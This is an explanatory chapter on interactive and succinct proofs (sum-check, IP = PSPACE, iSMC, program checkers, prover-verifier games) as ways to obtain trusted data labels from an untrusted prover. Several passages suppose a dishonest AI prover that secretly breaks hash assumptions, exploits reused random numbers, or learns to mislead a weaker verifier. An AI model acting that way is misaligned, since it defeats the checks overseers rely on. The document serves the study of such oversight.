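If the verifier stored the whole proof on its own disk, the guarantee would hold against any prover, but the proof may be enormous. For a run of a trillion steps with 8 bytes of state per step, the log takes 8 terabytes, and an encoding four times as long takes 32 terabytes. Copying that at a gigabyte a second takes about nine hours, while rerunning the program would take about twenty minutes.

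A hash commitment avoids the copying. A hash function turns any data into a short string, typically 32 bytes, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. The prover commits to the proof with a Merkle tree:

1. It hashes every entry of the proof.
2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains.
3. It sends the root to the verifier.
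4. When the verifier asks for an entry, the prover sends it together with the neighbouring hash at each level.
5. The verifier recomputes the path to the root and rejects if the result differs from the root it received.

For a proof with 2^30 entries (about a billion), each answer needs 30 neighbouring hashes, or 960 bytes. To change an entry after sending the root, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

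The prover can also avoid interaction with the verifier by computing the verifier's random choices from a hash of everything the prover has written so far. The result is a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), a short file that anyone can check later. However, a dishonest prover can then vary its proof in private until the hash produces choices that let a false proof pass. A soundness error of 2^−40 is small enough when the prover gets only one attempt, watched by the verifier, but a prover working in private would need about a trillion attempts, or some 30 hours at 10 million attempts a second. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that Flock, a recent SNARG, therefore aims for 128 bits of security, which means an attacker would need about 2^128 units of work.

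### What the proofs cost

Flock proves that a batch of hash computations is correct. Guan and colleagues ran its prover on one core of a cloud processor, and it took 19.8 seconds to prove about a million hash steps, or 19 microseconds per step. If a core can compute a step directly in a tenth of a microsecond, which is a rough guess, proving takes about 190 times as long as computing.

Part of that overhead comes from the cryptography. Guan and colleagues also built a version without hash commitments, in which the verifier resets the prover to an earlier state before each question. The prover in this version was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. However, this version also used lower security settings and a smaller number system, and skipped part of the encoding, so the speedup does not come only from removing the hashes.

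The same group measured verification time for a protocol of this type on circuits that take a majority vote over many table look-ups. For the largest circuit, with 67 million look-ups, direct evaluation took about 15.5 milliseconds and verification took 1.9 milliseconds. The prover took 0.9 seconds, about 59 times as long as direct evaluation. Below roughly seven million look-ups, verification was slower than direct evaluation. The look-ups were unusually fast, and with slower ones verification would save time on much smaller circuits.

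Researchers who can afford to run a program twice should therefore usually do that rather than pay for a proof. At the price used earlier, computing 1,000 labels that take one core-hour each costs $59 in total, and repeating the work costs another $59. If proving takes 60 times as long as computing, the proofs cost about $3,550. Proving the Swedish result would then have taken about 5,100 computer-years, compared with 85 to compute it. The expense makes sense when the prover has far more computing power than the verifier, or when many people need to check the same result.

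### When the prover is a very strong AI

Statistical soundness holds against any prover, however powerful. Freivalds' check and spot checks of a proof stored on the verifier's own disk both have this property. Computational soundness holds only against provers who cannot break a cryptographic assumption, for example that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Theorists call a proof system with only this weaker guarantee an argument.

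The difference matters because a trusted label needs a stated chance of error. With a hash commitment, that chance is tiny if the assumption holds, but a prover who has broken the hash function may be able to pass every time. Nobody can calculate the probability that a very strong AI has done this, and a dishonest AI would have no reason to say so.

Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-found results as grounds for caution. The best known concern the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH holds that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, when each of its conditions involves at most three variables, takes worst-case time that grows at least as fast as cⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above 1. Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written paper claiming to refute it.

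According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI dates its model's proof against the exponential time hypothesis to 16 October and the proof's check in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to the following day. The company announced the result on 26 October. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that would still refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have said their involvement does not certify the result.

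Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but people have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien made this point in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, though he said he expected the proof to survive review.

Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page alternative proof a month later. They say the main ideas are their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. In early December, Eurasia Review was still describing the OpenAI and Anthropic results as claims. Together, the machine checks and the third proof make it likely that ETH is false, though these reports include no result from the independent review.

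Refuting ETH would not by itself break hash commitments. ETH concerns how running time grows as formulas get larger, and an algorithm's running time can grow slowly enough to refute it while the algorithm remains useless against a particular 256-bit hash. Tamindir reports that both algorithms are purely theoretical, so they don't change the earlier estimates of how much computation a search takes. Williams asked OpenAI whether encryption was at risk, and the company was reasonably sure that it was not.

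A preprint dated 28 October may threaten other assumptions more directly. It builds on the ETH results and claims an algorithm that solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in less than exponential time. Some succinct arguments depend on this problem being hard. Guan and colleagues list the preprint as still under review. Even if it is correct, attacking the key sizes in use might remain impractical.

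The kind of soundness researchers need depends on who the prover is. Computational soundness is probably enough if they hire a firm to run an ordinary program, since the firm is unlikely to know an attack that cryptographers have missed. But if the prover is an AI that may be better at mathematics than the people who chose the hash function, the researchers have good reason to insist on statistical soundness.

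## How can an untrusted prover establish an answer that has no short certificate?

An untrusted prover can establish an answer that has no short certificate by responding to random questions. If the claim is false, the prover's responses will almost certainly become inconsistent. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these interactive proofs in 1985. Their soundness is statistical and doesn't depend on any hash function.

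### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same shape if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other, and that relabelling is a short certificate that they do. But nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of graphs with different shapes. There are about 9 × 10^157 ways to relabel a graph with 100 points, so a prover who claims that none of them turns one graph into the other can't go through them all.

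For a small example, let graph A be a ring of six points and graph B two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point lies on two lines. The prover claims that the shapes differ, and the verifier tests this as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers "A" or "B".
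4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong. Otherwise it starts again, for k rounds in all.

If the shapes differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell whether a drawing came from A or B. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A is as likely to produce any given drawing as a shuffled copy of B, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes k rounds with probability at most 2^(−k).

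Good programs can tell most pairs of graphs apart quickly, so researchers are unlikely to need this protocol for labels. But it shows why the verifier needs randomness, since a prover who could predict the coin tosses would pass every round. More generally, if the verifier's questions involve no chance, the prover can work them out beforehand and write down the whole conversation. That record is an ordinary certificate, so a conversation without randomness can prove only what NP-style checking already can.

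### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed around 1990, proves how many assignments satisfy a formula. It first turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Formula | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not-a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |

Take the formula (x1 or x2) and (not-x1 or x3). The rules turn it into

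p = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1 + x1x3).

When every variable is 0 or 1, p equals 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, because x3 has to be true when x1 is true, and x2 has to be true when x1 is false. So the sum of p over all eight assignments is 4.

Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value when x1 is 5 or 7. These values have no logical meaning, but the verifier can use them to catch false claims, because two distinct low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point.

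### The sum-check protocol on one example

The prover claims that the sum is 4, and both sides do all arithmetic modulo 101. The prime has to be larger than the number of assignments, because the protocol can't distinguish two counts that differ by a multiple of the prime.

1. The prover replaces x1 with an open variable X, adds up p over the four combinations of x2 and x3, and sends the result, (1 + X)(2 − X). The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add to 4. They are 2 and 2. It then draws the random number 5, where the polynomial has the value 6 × (−3) = −18, or 83 modulo 101.
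2. The prover now has to show that p adds up to 83 when x1 is 5. It leaves x2 open and sends 12X − 15. The values at 0 and 1 are −15 and −3, which add to −18, or 83. The verifier draws 7, where the polynomial has the value 69.
3. The prover has to show that p adds up to 69 when x1 is 5 and x2 is 7. It leaves x3 open and sends 92 − 14X. The values at 0 and 1 are 92 and 78, which add to 170, or 69. The verifier draws 10, where the polynomial has the value −48, or 53.
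4. The verifier calculates p at (5, 7, 10) itself. This gives (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 5 + 50) = −23 × 46 = −1,058, which is 53 modulo 101. The two values match, so it accepts the claim.

Each round removes one variable, and the verifier evaluates the formula only once. For three variables this saves little, but for 300 variables it replaces 2^300 evaluations with 300 rounds and one evaluation. If the formula has a thousand conditions with three variables each, the prover's polynomials have at most 3,300 coefficients in total. With a prime just above 2^300, they take about 125 kilobytes. The prover has far more work to do, since the obvious way to calculate the first polynomial is to add 2^299 terms.

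In the last step, the verifier must evaluate the formula at 5, 7 and 10, so the formula cannot include conditions that only a person can judge.

Now suppose the prover claims that five assignments satisfy the formula. Its first polynomial must have values at 0 and 1 that add to 5, so it can't send the true one. The table shows one way it might continue, with the same random numbers:

| Random number | Honest polynomial | Its value there | False polynomial | Its value there |
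|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 + X − X² | 83 | 2 + 2X − X² | 88 |
| 7 | 12X − 15 | 69 | 17X − 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 92 − 14X | 53 | 92 + 21X | 100 |

Every false polynomial passes the check on its values at 0 and 1. But the conversation ends with the claim that p is 100 at (5, 7, 10), and the verifier calculates that it is 53.

The prover escapes only if the verifier draws a number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree. For the false polynomial in the first row, that number is 0. The remaining claim would then be true, and the prover could answer honestly from there on. In the first round both polynomials have degree at most 2, so they agree at no more than 2 of the 101 numbers. In the other two rounds they have degree at most 1 and agree at no more than one. The soundness error is therefore at most

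(2 + 1 + 1)/101 = 4/101, or about 4%.

The verifier has to check the degree of each polynomial, because a false polynomial of higher degree could agree with the true one at many more points. A larger prime makes the error bound much smaller. With 2^61 − 1, the bound for the same formula is below 2 in 10^18.

### When the prover knows the random numbers

The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. If it knew the first number would be 5, it could send 25 + 57X − X². Its values at 0 and 1 add to 5 modulo 101, as the false claim requires, but its value at 5 is 83, the same as for the true polynomial. The prover could then answer the rest honestly and pass.

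For the same reason, a record of the conversation doesn't convince anyone else. People who download a labelled data set must either trust the researchers who ran the verifier or run the conversation again with their own random numbers. A SNARG would avoid this by taking the random numbers from a hash, but its guarantee depends on the hash function.

The stated error also depends on the mathematical analysis being right, and published analyses of such proof systems have contained mistakes. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) lists several. One description of how to derive the random numbers from a hash left out some values that the prover should have hashed, which made several implementations vulnerable.

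They therefore proved the soundness of sum-check in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their theorem bounds the error by the number of variables times the total degree, divided by the prime. That gives 12/101 for the example, which is looser than the count above because it uses the total degree in every round. The theorem covers the protocol, not any particular software.

### "For all" and "there exists"

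Many questions involve more than a single count. For example, White can force a win if there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is another White move, and so on. Formulas can express this with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

Both fit into the polynomials. "There exists a y" means that the formula holds for y = 0 or for y = 1, and "for all y" means that it holds for y = 0 and for y = 1. Take the condition that exactly one of x and y is true, which becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). At y = 0 this equals x, and at y = 1 it equals 1 − x. The order of the quantifiers matters:

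- "For every x there is a y" is true, because y can be the opposite of x. Combining x and 1 − x with the rule for "or" gives 1 − x + x². This is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, and the product is 1.
- "There is a y that works for every x" is false. Combining y and 1 − y with the rule for "and" gives y − y². This is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so "or" gives 0.

However, each quantifier combines two copies of the polynomial, which can double the degree in the remaining variables. After 300 quantifiers, the polynomial could be far too long to send.

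The remedy is to replace x² with x, which changes nothing when x is 0 or 1. In the example, 1 − x + x² becomes 1 and y − y² becomes 0. The verifier must check each replacement too, so the prover sends the polynomial as it was before the replacement, with one variable left open. The verifier draws a straight line through the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, checks that the line agrees with the current claim, and then picks a new random number for that variable. If the prover needs to send only quadratic polynomials, each replacement adds at most 2 divided by the prime to the chance of error.

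Shamir proved in 1992 that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof that the verifier can check in polynomial time. Conversely, every question with such a proof is in PSPACE, because a program can go through all possible conversations one at a time, reusing the same memory, and calculate the best chance any prover has of getting the claim accepted. Theorists write the combined result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions with such a proof.

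Interactive proofs fill the main gap that certificates leave in a labelled data set, which is the missing "no" answers. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, the prover shows that the number of satisfying assignments is 0. More generally, if a question is in PSPACE, so is its opposite, so the prover can establish a "no" as well as a "yes". Exact counts also settle the close cases that researchers have to discard when they estimate counts by sampling, even if the margin is a single assignment.

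The verifier no longer has to read the whole tree of moves to check that a player has a winning strategy. In the earlier chess example, Black had thirty legal moves at each of twenty turns. Five yes-or-no variables can encode a choice between thirty moves. If White also has thirty at each turn, the forty moves take 200 variables, plus those that describe the board. The verifier's work grows polynomially with the size of the formula built from these variables, not with the number of lines of play.

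### From the theorem to working software

Solvers for ordinary formulas already produce certificates of unsatisfiability, but these can take up hundreds of gibibytes and, in extreme cases, hundreds of tebibytes, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024). An interactive proof would spare the verifier from reading them. But the provers in the textbook protocols build the complete truth table, which has 2^n rows for n variables, even for a formula that a good solver could settle in a second.

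Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, avoided the truth table by using binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, ends at "true" or "false", and merges identical parts. For the sum-check example, the chart tests x1, then x3 if x1 is true and x2 if it is false. A test of a variable x that leads to u when x is false and to v when x is true corresponds to the polynomial

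(1 − x)u + xv.

The whole chart gives (1 − x1)x2 + x1x3, which is p with every square replaced. A program can calculate its value at any numbers by going through the chart once. If every variable is ½, the value is ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. A claim about how many assignments satisfy the formula is therefore equivalent to a claim about the polynomial's value at that one point.

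The prover also needs the quadratic polynomials that exist before each replacement. Couillard and colleagues found that the standard procedure for combining two diagrams produces these polynomials as intermediate steps, if it works through the variables level by level. The prover therefore gets them with almost no extra computation while solving the problem, and then only has to evaluate them at the verifier's random numbers.

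Couillard and colleagues built this into blic, a solver for quantified formulas, and tested it on 172 false formulas from a 2022 competition. With a limit of ten minutes per formula, blic solved 96. The competition's winner, which produced no certificates, solved 98, and two solvers that did produce them solved 87 and 91. They report that proving an answer took about 2.8 times as long as computing it. The soundness error was at most 10^(−8.9), or about one in 800 million. They left out another part of the competition, whose formulas have many variables and are poorly suited to decision diagrams, so blic would probably compare less well on quantified formulas in general.

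They also tested it on a game in which players place dominoes in a row. For the largest true formula, blic compares as follows with PGBDDQ, a solver that uses decision diagrams too but writes ordinary certificates:

| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and proving | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Data exchanged or size of certificate | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Checking | 0.95 seconds | 86 minutes |

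The results for the largest false formula were almost the same, so the method handled true and false formulas about equally well. Part of the difference comes from how PGBDDQ is implemented. PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, and it stores its certificates as text, which slows them down.

Modern solvers for ordinary formulas don't use decision diagrams. In a 2024 paper, Czerner and colleagues designed an interactive proof for a version of the Davis–Putnam procedure from the 1960s, which repeatedly combines two conditions into a new one. For example, "a or b" and "not-a or c" together give "b or c". If the procedure reaches a condition with nothing left in it, the formula is unsatisfiable.

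The usual polynomials don't follow these steps, so the 2024 paper uses a different translation, in which the polynomial counts the conditions that an assignment breaks. In its experiments, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than one that checked an ordinary certificate, while the prover was slower by a nearly constant factor. But modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, and the paper leaves open whether a practical interactive proof exists for these solvers.

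### A model checker that proves its answers

A model checker takes a description of a system and decides whether a stated property holds. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) describes the first model checker that proves its answers interactively. It accepts properties written in Computation Tree Logic (CTL), which expresses what a system can do or must eventually do. It can also restrict these properties to runs in which certain conditions keep recurring, such as a scheduler giving every process a turn.

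Take a controller for an airlock with two doors. We want to know whether it can ever open both doors at once. If 40 yes-or-no variables describe the system, it has about a trillion possible states. iSMC represents whole sets of states as decision diagrams, so it doesn't need to list them:

1. It starts with the set of all states in which both doors are open.
2. It adds every state from which a single step leads into the set.
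3. It repeats step 2 until the set stops growing.
4. It checks whether the set contains a starting state. If not, the controller can never open both doors.

The solver in iSMC does this. It keeps a trace of its operations on the diagrams, with assertions such as "the set has stopped growing" and "the set contains no starting state". The prover sends this trace to the verifier, which can read it but doesn't carry out the operations.

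To check that two sets are equal, the verifier picks a random value for each variable and asks the prover for the values of both polynomials at that point. If the values differ, the verifier rejects. If they agree, it still has to check that they are correct, so it works backwards through the trace. Each round replaces a claim about the result of an operation with claims about its inputs. If the old claim was false, at least one of the new ones is very probably false too. The last claims are about single variables and constants, which the verifier can check itself. To prove that two sets differ, the prover names a point at which their polynomials have different values, and the verifier checks those values in the same way.

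For n variables and a trace of N operations, a false assertion passes with probability at most

(4nN + n)/p,

where p is again a large prime. Czerner and colleagues used 2^61 − 1, and the bound never exceeded 2.54 × 10^(−7) in their experiments, or about one in four million. A second run with new random numbers would reduce this to less than one in ten trillion.

iSMC was tested on 53 problems from a 2025 hardware verification competition, limited to those it could finish within 15 minutes. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. But on problems with long traces and small diagrams, the verifier took almost as long as the prover. The trace can become exponentially long in the worst case, so iSMC doesn't always achieve the short verification that IP = PSPACE shows is possible. Another way of computing the sets keeps the trace short but makes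 the solver much slower.

The solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that produces no proofs. The main reason is that NuSMV calculates predecessors with a fast operation that nobody yet knows how to certify directly. Solving and proving together took about twice as long as solving alone, so a proved answer takes roughly twelve times as long as one from NuSMV. At the price used earlier, 1,000 labels that take NuSMV one core-hour each would cost about $690 with iSMC, compared with $118 for running NuSMV twice. As with spot checks, running the program twice is therefore the better choice unless someone untrusted does the computing.

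Researchers who use iSMC also have to choose the right version of the protocol. The original works backwards through the computation, so the prover has to keep all its diagrams in memory until the end. Czerner and colleagues developed a variant that follows the order of the computation, which lets the prover delete diagrams as it goes. Together with other improvements, this reduced memory use by a factor of 16 compared with the 2023 software. But the variant reuses the same random numbers throughout, so a prover that remembers earlier questions can cheat, much like the prover who knew that the next number would be 5. Czerner and colleagues consider the variant reasonable when the prover is software that may have bugs but isn't malicious. If the prover is an AI, researchers should use the original order, and the timings may differ somewhat.

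### What such a label would look like

For the invented airlock, an entry in a labelled data set might contain the following:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question for the model | Can this controller ever open both doors at once? (with a description of the controller) |
| Formal question | The controller as a file of logical rules, and the property "a state with both doors open is reachable" |
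| Trusted label | No |
| Chance that a false answer would have passed | At most 2.54 × 10^(−7) |
| How the researchers obtained it | One interactive proof in the original order, with random numbers drawn during the conversation |

Researchers could then change one rule of the controller so that the answer becomes "yes", and prove that answer the same way. The two entries would share the same question and almost the same description, so it would be hard for a probe to predict the label from the wording.

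The proof covers the operations in the trace. The researchers must also check that these are the operations the algorithm prescribes for this controller and this property, and that the formal rules match the description the model reads. If the description says that the inner door locks automatically but the file omits this, the label can be wrong even though the proof is valid. As with a simulation, the label applies only to the rules, so a broken sensor or jammed lock could still open both doors of a real airlock.

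## Who can do the prover's work, and can a language model learn it?

So far, solver programs have done the prover's work in interactive proofs for questions without short certificates. Neural networks have learned to prove their answers to some simpler problems. In those experiments, the guarantee held against every prover only when people had written the verifier and proved it sound.

### Why a good hunch is not a proof

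Suppose a language model can predict whether formulas with 60 variables are satisfiable, and is right 95% of the time. It correctly predicts that one formula is unsatisfiable, and the researchers ask it to prove this with the sum-check protocol. Its first message has to be a polynomial that is the sum of 2^59 terms. Because the formula is unsatisfiable, the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are both 0, but its values at other numbers usually aren't, and the prediction doesn't help to find them. The obvious method takes about 10^18 evaluations of the formula, which would take one core about 3,700 years and cost $1.9 million at the speed and price assumed earlier.

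The messages also have to be exactly right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that classical proof systems don't guarantee that an "almost honest" prover can convince the verifier. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each of the 60 messages right, it would complete the proof only 55% of the time.

Solver programs can often avoid computing the full sum. One solver, blic, took only about 2.8 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. But the proof then comes from the solver, so the label does not depend on the language model's knowledge. Researchers can still use such labels to test truth probes, but only on questions that some program can answer. A chess network may evaluate a crowded middlegame position correctly without any search, but if no solver can handle the position, nobody can turn that evaluation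 into a trusted label.

### Proofs that cost little more than the computation

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 that the prover's work doesn't have to be exponential if the computation itself isn't. Theorists call such proofs doubly efficient. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is faster still. The proof treats the computation as a circuit, with layers of simple operations called gates:

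1. The prover evaluates the whole circuit and sends the output.
2. The two sides use sum-check to turn the claim about the output into a claim about the layer below.
3. They repeat this layer by layer until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier can check itself.

Each sum now runs over the gates of one layer, whose values the prover has already calculated, instead of over all possible assignments. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 layers with about a million gates each, or a billion gates in total. Numbering the gates in a layer takes 20 bits, and sum-check needs two rounds per bit, so each layer takes about 40 rounds. The verifier therefore reads about three numbers in each of about 40,000 rounds. It also needs a compact description of how the gates connect, so the method works best for circuits with a regular structure.

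The verifier's work grows with the number of layers. If a program takes a trillion steps that each depend on the one before, its circuit may have so many layers that the verifier saves no work. In 2016, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum designed an interactive proof that avoids this problem for polynomial-time programs with little memory.

Soundness in these proofs is statistical, so it holds against every prover. But the proofs don't make an infeasible computation feasible. A circuit that tries every assignment of 60 variables has more than 10^18 gates, and the prover still has to evaluate them. Doubly-efficient proofs help a weak verifier check work that a stronger machine could already do.

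### Asking the same program related questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a different approach in 1989. Their program checker tests a program's answer to one question by asking the same program related questions. For a given problem, a checker receives a question x and a program P that may have bugs. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- If P is right on every question, the checker accepts P's answer to x with high probability.
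- If P's answer to x is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability, however P answers the other questions.

If P is right about input x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may either accept or reject the answer. Not counting the time P takes, the checker must also be faster than any known method of solving the problem, because otherwise it could compute the answer itself. P only needs to be able to solve the problem it is meant to solve, whereas the prover in an ordinary interactive proof may have to solve much harder problems than the one it is asked about.

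The protocol for telling two graphs apart becomes a checker with a small change. Take the ring of six points and the two triangles again, and suppose P answers that their shapes differ. The checker then does the following:

1. It tosses a coin to choose the ring or the triangles, and relabels the chosen graph at random.
2. It asks P whether the result has the same shape as the ring.
3. It rejects if P answers "different" for a relabelled ring or "same" for relabelled triangles. Otherwise it starts again.

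As in the interactive proof, P can pass with a false answer only by guessing every coin toss correctly. A faulty program that always answers "different" fails the first time the coin selects the ring.

If P answers that two graphs have the same shape, the checker uses P to find the relabelling. It attaches a distinctive cluster of extra points to one point of the first graph, then attaches the same cluster to each point of the second graph in turn until P answers "same". The checker pairs those two points and continues with the next point and a different cluster. For graphs with six points, this takes at most 21 questions. Finally, the checker uses the pairs to compare the two graphs line by line, so it never accepts a false "same".

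The graph check is a consistency check that provably gives a false claim only a tiny chance of passing, no matter how the prover answers. An ordinary consistency check might ask a model the same question in ten different wordings, and a model with a firm false belief would pass.

Language models make occasional mistakes, but the graph check can allow for them. Suppose the researchers ask 200 questions and accept the claim that the shapes differ if the model gets at least 150 right. If the claim is false, each answer is right with probability one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of reaching 150 is at most exp(−25), or less than one in ten billion. If the claim is true and the model recognises 90% of the relabelled graphs, it gets fewer than 150 right with probability at most exp(−9), or about one in 8,000. Sum-check can't tolerate errors in this way, because each of its messages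 builds on the previous one.

A label obtained this way also helps in testing probes, because it shows that the model contains the relevant knowledge. The model can pass only if it can tell the two shapes apart. When a solver supplies the proof, researchers have to establish separately that the model has this knowledge.

Theorists know checkers for many problems, including sorting, matrix multiplication and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and for some much harder ones. The prover's messages in sum-check are a kind of count, so a program that can count satisfying assignments can supply them. This gives a checker for counting problems, and Shamir's proof gives one for the hardest problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund later gave one for the hardest problems that programs can solve in exponential time. Their checker relies on P being a fixed program whose answers don't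 depend on earlier questions. To use a language model as P, researchers would have to start a new session for every question and switch off random sampling.

No one knows whether satisfiability has a checker. The "yes" answers are easy to check. If P answers that a formula with 300 variables is satisfiable, the checker asks whether it is still satisfiable with the first variable set to true, fixes that variable accordingly, and moves on to the next. After 300 questions it has a complete assignment to test. The "no" answers are again harder, because the known interactive proofs of unsatisfiability need a prover that can count satisfying assignments, and a program that only decides whether one exists probably can't do that. If someone found a checker, a model that was very good at judging satisfiability could prove its "no" answers without a solver.

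### Training a prover for a fixed verifier

Researchers can also train a model to produce the proof. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier and prove that it has a small soundness error s, even against a prover that knows the verifier's program and has unlimited computing power.

Training therefore affects only how often the model proves its answers. Amit and colleagues call this rate, averaged over questions from a particular distribution, the model's verifiability. If the verifiability is β, the model's answers are right with probability at least β − s. More importantly for trusted labels, the verifier checks each answer individually, so researchers can discard any that the model fails to prove.

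The paper proposes two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own conversations with the verifier and learns from the ones the verifier accepts.

To test the approach, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two integers and prove the result. A standard proof uses Bézout's identity. For 1,071 and 462, the model would answer 21 and add the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both integers and that

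−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both integers also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. According to the Papernotes website's summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the model proved its answer in 96% of cases after transcript learning with annotated training examples.

The two numbers in this proof are a short certificate, so the result shows that a network can learn to supply certificates, but not that it can learn the prover's part in a protocol like sum-check. Transcript learning also needs someone who can already do the prover's work. For sum-check, researchers could generate transcripts only for formulas that a solver can handle, and would have to hope that what the model learned would carry over to larger ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't need transcripts, but a model that never convinces the verifier has no successes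 to learn from.

If a model managed to prove answers to larger questions than it was trained on, the labels would be as reliable as before, because the soundness error doesn't depend on how the model learned or why it succeeded.

### Training the verifier as well

People can't write a sound verifier for every question. For example, nobody has a formal test for whether a program matches an English description of what it should do. Researchers have therefore also tried to train the verifier.

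*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover–verifier games, in which two networks learn together. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if "yes" is wrong. The aim is for the verifier to learn which of the prover's messages it can rely on.

The outcome depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information, because the verifier would learn to use any clue against it. If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can choose to give the right answer to that question, and no method of checking proofs emerges. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders and found only two in which the equilibria (the points where neither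 side gains by changing its strategy) were exactly the sound and complete protocols. In both, the verifier commits first and the question appears afterwards.

They tested the idea on two small tasks. In one, the prover saw a single bit and sent a symbol, which could be "1" only if the bit was 1. In the other, the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in an image of 10 × 10 pixels. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look.

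After training, the researchers froze the verifier and tried to fool it by training the prover further and, separately, by using an optimiser to find messages the verifier would accept. On a scale where 1 means the verifier never accepted a false claim, it scored 1.0 on the first task, and 1.0 and 0.99 on the second. A verifier trained with a prover that always tried to help scored 0 in every test, because it had learned to trust the prover's messages without checking them.

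These scores cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find. To trust a label, researchers would need to bound the verifier's chance of accepting each possible false proof, which neither test does.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models through several rounds of reinforcement learning, mainly to make solutions easier for people to read. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) report in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool with adversarial attacks. The evidence for soundness again comes from particular attacks.

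Hammond and Adam-Day also found a weakness in the 2021 game. The prover sends only one message, as with an ordinary certificate, and the theoretical results depend on restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. Without those assumptions, an equilibrium might not be a valid proof system. They therefore designed a game in which the two sides exchange several messages, and proved that its equilibria correspond to valid interactive proofs. The theorem assumes that the verifier commits first and that training minimises the verifier's error on the worst possible question.

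Their experiments didn't meet these assumptions, because training reduced the average error instead. In the first experiment, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same shape. The researchers limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't solve the task alone. With the multi-round protocol, the verifier learned to recognise nearly all the pairs with the same shape. It could do this by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for a similar point in the other. This result mainly concerns completeness, not soundness.

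In the second experiment, the verifier had to judge whether a Python program met a description in English. For each programming problem, the researchers took two solutions written by people and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o served as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds, each time on earlier conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

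The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with training it alone. However, the verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs. Its accuracy rose considerably when the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true label during training, so part of the 11% is probably due to a weak baseline.

To get closer to the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the trained models ten times on every test item and counted the items that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer such items than the verifier alone. This test is more demanding than average accuracy, but it still covers only the trained provers. They warn that their methods are weaker than the theory that inspired them and that nobody should treat them as a guarantee of safety. They also note that part of the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker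 one.

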